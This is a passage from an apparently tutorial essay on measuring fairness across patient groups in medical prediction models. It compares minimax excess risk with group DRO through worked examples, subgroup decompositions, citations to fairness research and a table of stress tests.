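The gain at C may also be luck. Suppose the two models give different diagnoses to 14 of C's patients, and the minimax excess model is right about 10 of them. The difference in error rates is then 6 points, with a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take nearly 600 patients.

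A negative excess means that the shared model did better on a group than the model used to set that group's reference. If the difference is more than sampling error, the reference is too high, because R_g* can't exceed any candidate's risk. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports an example of a shared model doing better. In preliminary tests, separate classifiers for each group had higher error rates than a shared one because each had fewer examples to learn from.

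Checking the trained model also requires held-out losses. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes an image classifier that reached perfect training accuracy on an easy and a hard group of equal size, but was still less accurate on the hard group's test images.

It also helps to report more than one measure. In Konti and colleagues' breast-scan experiment, the competing method with the highest worst-group accuracy (64.5%) also had the highest worst-group log loss. Their own method had the lowest log loss and an accuracy of 62.2%. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, while accuracy treats all mistakes the same.

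### Disagreement that looks like noise

Suppose that a group consists of two equal halves. Every outcome is 0.1 in one half and 0.5 in the other, and the model has no features, so it predicts a constant c. Under squared error, its risk on the group is

½(c − 0.1)² + ½(c − 0.5)² = (c − 0.3)² + 0.04.

The reference is therefore 0.04, and the prediction 0.3 has no excess risk, so in the report this would look like a noisy group that the model serves perfectly. But the outcomes contain no noise. If we split the group, each half has a reference of 0, and the same prediction has an excess of 0.04 on both. The 0.04 came from the difference between the halves, or equivalently from the lack of a feature that distinguishes them.

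A small subgroup can have a much higher loss. If 90% of the outcomes are 0.1 and 10% are 0.5, the best constant prediction is 0.14, which again has no excess risk on the whole group. Its loss is about 0.002 on the majority and 0.13 on the minority.

For any group g made up of subgroups h with shares w_h,

Σ_h w_h [R_h(f) − R_h*] = [R_g(f) − R_g*] + [R_g* − Σ_h w_h R_h*].

The last bracket is the part of the reference due to disagreement between subgroups. It is never negative, as with the mixtures of hospitals A and B, so at least one subgroup has an excess at least as large as the group's. Splitting a group can therefore reveal excess risk but can't reduce the worst excess.

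The split has to use information available before the outcome. Dividing fair coin tosses into heads and tails would also give two references of zero, but only because the coin's noise is treated as avoidable. A developer who tries many splits will find some large differences by chance, and should measure the excess on patients whose data were not used in the search.

Chen and colleagues searched for such subgroups in US census data, where a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the women who earned that much and 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. The researchers suggest that the recorded variables may explain men's salaries in management better than women's, and that finer job categories could help. These are differences in raw error, so the developer would still need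 a reference for each subgroup to know how much of the error was avoidable.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues divide each group's expected loss into three parts. *Noise* is the Bayes risk. *Bias* is how far the model's typical prediction, over possible training sets, is from the best possible one. *Variance* is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. More training examples reduce variance, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and only new variables reduce noise. If two groups have different noise, giving them equal losses requires new information or extra bias or variance.

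A high reference is not proof of noise, since a better class of models may lower it.

To see whether more data would help, Chen and colleagues fit a curve to each group's loss as the training set grows:

loss = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. In the census data, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. A developer can draw the same curve for each group's own model. If the curve is still falling, the reference is probably too high. The limit δ is hard to estimate, though, because the first term usually dominates at practical sample sizes.

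Measuring the noise is harder still. For men in the census data, one method put the lowest possible error rate between 10% and 19%, and another put it between 0.1% and 4%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that researchers often propose unequal noise as a source of unfairness but usually lack the Bayes-optimal classifier needed to measure it. According to *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a precise estimate requires repeated observations of the same person, such as a student's scores from taking one test several times.

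Comparing two models on the same group avoids this difficulty, because the noise cancels.

### Does an unavoidable loss still count?

One objection to excess risk is that it subtracts most of hospital B's 34% error rate from the objective, though B's patients still bear all of it. B's reference is high because the hospital doesn't run the blood test, which may itself be unfair. If the hospital can't afford the test, errors on its patients count for less because it is poor.

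A defender can reply that group DRO doesn't provide the test either. In the invented table, group DRO lowers B's error rate by 3 points relative to the minimax excess model, but raises A's by 8 and C's by 3. Unequal losses also don't prove that the developer chose a bad model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictors generally perform unequally across groups when the data reflect real disparities.

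Requiring equal losses across groups can lead to *levelling down*, in which a method reduces inequality by lowering performance. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) reports that most fairness methods in computer vision made groups more equal but lowered average recall (the share of true cases found) in every group. Neither group DRO nor minimax excess risk rewards equality itself, so harming a better-off group doesn't improve the score. But neither rule penalizes that harm as long as the group's loss, or its excess risk under the second rule, stays below that of the worst group.

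Even someone who accepts subtracting unavoidable loss may object that a 4-point excess counts the same at B as at C, because an avoidable error could matter more to patients who already face many unavoidable ones, as those at B do. Group DRO gives B much more priority than this objection requires, since losses at A have no effect on its objective while they stay below B's. A developer could instead multiply B's excess by a stated factor, so that others can at least criticize the judgment behind it.

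Chen and colleagues prefer to change the data, arguing that trading accuracy for fairness makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure further useful variables. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) likewise notes that changing the algorithm may not help when the task is much harder for one group. B's high raw loss is a reason to pay for blood tests there, even though its small excess risk gives little reason to choose another model. An error rate of 34% may be too high for any use at B, so the developer also needs a limit on raw loss.

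The choice of loss can affect which group appears worse off. In the census data, the model had an overall error rate about 8.5 points higher for men, but it missed 45% of high-earning women compared with 39% of high-earning men. The intervals for the last two figures overlap, so that difference is less certain. A developer who compared only overall error rates would see no sign of a problem for women.

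Both raw and excess losses can mislead if the records don't represent the patients the model will serve. Suppose B's records cover only patients who returned to the hospital, and ill patients returned more often, especially if they were old. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best model for such records may not be the best for the full population. The developer can't detect this problem from the records alone and needs to know how patients came to be included in them.

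### Groups below the worst case

In the guessing problem with means of 0.1 and 0.5, the smallest possible worst excess was 0.04, at a prediction of 0.3. Suppose there is also a third group whose outcomes are always 0.8, and the model can recognize it from a feature. Any prediction for this group between 0.6 and 1.0 keeps its excess at or below 0.04, so the worst excess across the three groups is the same for all these predictions. Predicting 0.8 would remove the third group's excess without increasing the others', but it would not improve the objective.

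During training, a group's weight shrinks while its excess risk is below the worst group's, so the model may stop improving on that group. Mo and colleagues note that ties between the worst groups are common at the minimax excess solution. In the invented table, groups B and C tie at an excess of 4 points, and group A's excess of 3 points may be higher than necessary.

To check for avoidable errors, the developer can hold the worst excess at 4 points and minimize the average loss. If A's error rate falls from 9% to 8%, the original model misdiagnosed 50 of A's held-out patients without lowering the worst excess. The staged refinement for stalled reinforcement learning extends this idea by repeating the worst-case step on the remaining levels.

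### Stress tests

The developer can check how much the result depends on earlier choices by changing them one at a time. This includes changing each reference separately, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't affect the result.

In the invented table, C's reference could be as low as 6%, which would make the worst excess 16 points for the average-loss model, 13 for group DRO and 10 for minimax excess. The interval's upper end is 18%, but the minimax excess model already has a 16% loss on C, so the reference shouldn't be higher than that (ignoring sampling error in the 16%). With a reference of 16%, the worst excesses are 6, 11 and 4 points. The minimax excess model has the smallest worst excess in both cases. The developer should also retrain with each altered reference, since a model outside the table might do better.

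Retraining on random resamples of the data tests for a different source of error, sampling error. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses two groups that share a predictor and shows that sampling error can move risk from one group to the other. In any one sample, at most one group can benefit, and the other's loss outweighs that gain in the weighted total. A group may therefore look well served in a single training run only because sampling error happened to lower its risk.

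| Test | Result that needs attention | Choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Split groups by features known in advance | A subgroup has a much larger excess than its group | The list of groups, or the model's features |
| Add and remove candidate models | Two existing models change places | The reference set |
| Move each reference to the ends of its interval | A different model wins | The reference estimates, or the amount of data for that group |
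| Add random noise to one group's outcomes, then re-estimate its reference (squared error only) | The predictions change by more than sampling error | The reference code, or training that memorizes the data |
| Retrain on resampled data | The worst group changes from run to run | The size of the training set, or the complexity of the model |
| Hold the worst excess fixed and minimize average loss | Some groups improve at no cost to the worst | The training objective |
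| Compare each raw loss with a preset limit | A group exceeds the limit | Data collection, or the decision to use the model there |

The developer should begin with the splits, because a new list of groups requires new references and another round of training. Each round also reuses the held-out patients, so after many rounds the winning model's score may be partly due to luck. The developer should therefore set aside some patients from every group for a single final evaluation. Hospital C has only 100 held-out patients, so it may have to recruit new ones.
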